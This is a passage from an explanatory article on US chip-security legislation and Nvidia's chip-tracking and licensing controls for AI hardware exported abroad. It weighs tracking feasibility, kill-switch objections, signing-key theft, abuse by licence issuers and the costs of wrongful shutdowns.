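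The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to check whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. The Secretary would choose the mechanism, which could be hardware, software or site audits.

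The act therefore requires detection, with considerable flexibility. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not require makers to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. It also let existing security practices count towards compliance, and allowed the Secretary to waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. Eastland reports that the final bill changed little and would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The bill does not include an operating licence.

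Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's later decisions make it hard to believe that it considers tracking infeasible.

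### Nvidia's tracking software

When NVIDIA first announced the monitoring service in December 2025, it said the service was optional and stressed that the software could read data from chips but not change how they worked. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the service was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

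That changed on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control programmes. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, often called neoclouds, will have to use Fleet Intelligence to prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as one leading AI developer uses for training, so the service presumably doesn't cover most of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers to check that chips are where they should be.

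Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has not given a start date or said how it will verify locations. Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia's software could estimate which country a chip is in from signal delays. If Nvidia uses this method, the reliability of the result will depend on whether the reply is signed by the chip itself or only by its server.

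The service is the nearest thing to a large trial of remote checks on AI chips. Work on stronger mechanisms is much less advanced. The flexible enclosures received about $4 million from two charitable funders in November 2024 and had an early prototype the same month. However, the LessWrong post describes them as not ready for use and says no project was active when the post was published. CNAS has recommended that NIST, the US standards agency, write technical standards and that the government offer public prizes for finding flaws in existing chips.

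### Nvidia and China on kill switches

In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China accused Nvidia of building remote shut-off and tracking functions into its chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. The accusation concerned the H20, a version of Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain itself, and that it denied the accusation in a statement published in English and Chinese.

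Nvidia also addressed that statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, to American politicians. It argues that a hard-wired kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could use and no customer could remove, and that it would damage trust in American technology. The company compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip meant to preserve the US government's access to private communications. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made users suspicious. CNAS also considers the Clipper chip a bad design, but replies that a licence need not give anyone access to a customer's data. The issuer has to identify the chip but doesn't need to know what it is computing. CNAS considers a better comparison to be the security module that Apple's phones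 have long contained, which allows only approved software to run.

Both sides are partly right. The Clipper chip is weak evidence about licences but strong evidence about how buyers react when a foreign government can access their hardware. Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers install "with the user's knowledge and consent". But a foreign neocloud that now has to install it can do little to withhold consent except go without Nvidia's chips.

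### If somebody steals a signing key

Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies most strongly to signing keys, though the harm depends on which key is stolen. A thief with only the licence key could issue licences to unlock every chip that accepts them, which would end the regulator's control. He could not shut any chips down, because a chip under this system stops when it receives no licence, and there is no stop command to forge.

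An attacker with the key that signs the chips' software could write an update that erases or locks them, much as DirecTV's signal put pirate cards into an endless loop. This danger exists even without licences, because Nvidia's chips already accept signed software, and hackers stole some of the company's signing certificates in 2022. Forced updates would make it worse, because an owner who has to install an update within 30 days has less time to discover a problem with it.

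An attacker could also stop chips without stealing anything, by disabling the licence issuer. If renewal dates are spread evenly, one thirtieth of the chips with 30-day licences would stop each day, and all of them would have stopped after 30 days. With 365-day licences, only about 8% would have stopped by then.

Petrie's safeguards for the licence key (several signers and a separate key for each batch of chips) would also limit the damage from a stolen software key. A second issuer in another country could take over if the first failed. Owners could test each update on a few chips before installing it on the rest. None of these measures is unusual in banking, but a government hostile to the issuer would have good reason to try to obtain the keys.

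### Other suppliers, abuse and mistakes

A buyer who dislikes the licence may look for chips without one. CNAS argues that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so an agreement among them would leave buyers with no equally good alternative. This holds only while their lead lasts. A licensed chip is an improvement for a company that export controls would otherwise exclude completely. But a European company that can now buy chips without restrictions would get a worse product for the same money, and CNAS itself warns that heavy American controls encourage foreign firms to do without American parts.

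Licences can hardly reduce Nvidia's sales in China, where the company has told investors to expect no revenue. Another bill attached to the defence package would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. Nvidia has more to lose in countries that are still choosing between suppliers and have watched the dispute over the H20.

These countries may worry more about the licence issuer than about hackers. A government that can refuse licences to smugglers can also refuse them to a country with which it has a trade dispute. A treaty could require several governments to sign each licence, but then any one of them could block every licence. If any two of five signatures were enough, owners would be protected from a hostile issuer, but a smuggler would need only two friendly governments. O'Gara and colleagues also list chip owners' privacy as an unsolved problem, because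 reports to a regulator could reveal trade secrets.

Nvidia points out that its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where a shutdown could cost lives. CNAS would limit licences mainly to data-center chips. That would avoid the worst cases, but some risk would remain because hospitals use data centers too. Slowing a chip down would be less dangerous than stopping it.

Honest mistakes would still be expensive. If a cluster of 100,000 chips earns $2 per chip per hour, a wrongful shutdown costs $4.8 million a day. Nintendo's apparent server error in September 2026 left some owners without online play for about two days. If each chip asked for renewal only on the last day of a 30-day licence, a three-day failure at the issuer would stop 10,000 of the 100,000 chips. The loss could exceed those chips' earnings, because a training run may have to wait for them.

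The issuer could prevent this by letting chips renew ten days early. It could also give owners two weeks' grace while they appeal a refusal. But a smuggler can appeal too, and a chip with a 30-day licence would then keep working for up to 44 days after the issuer discovered the smuggling.
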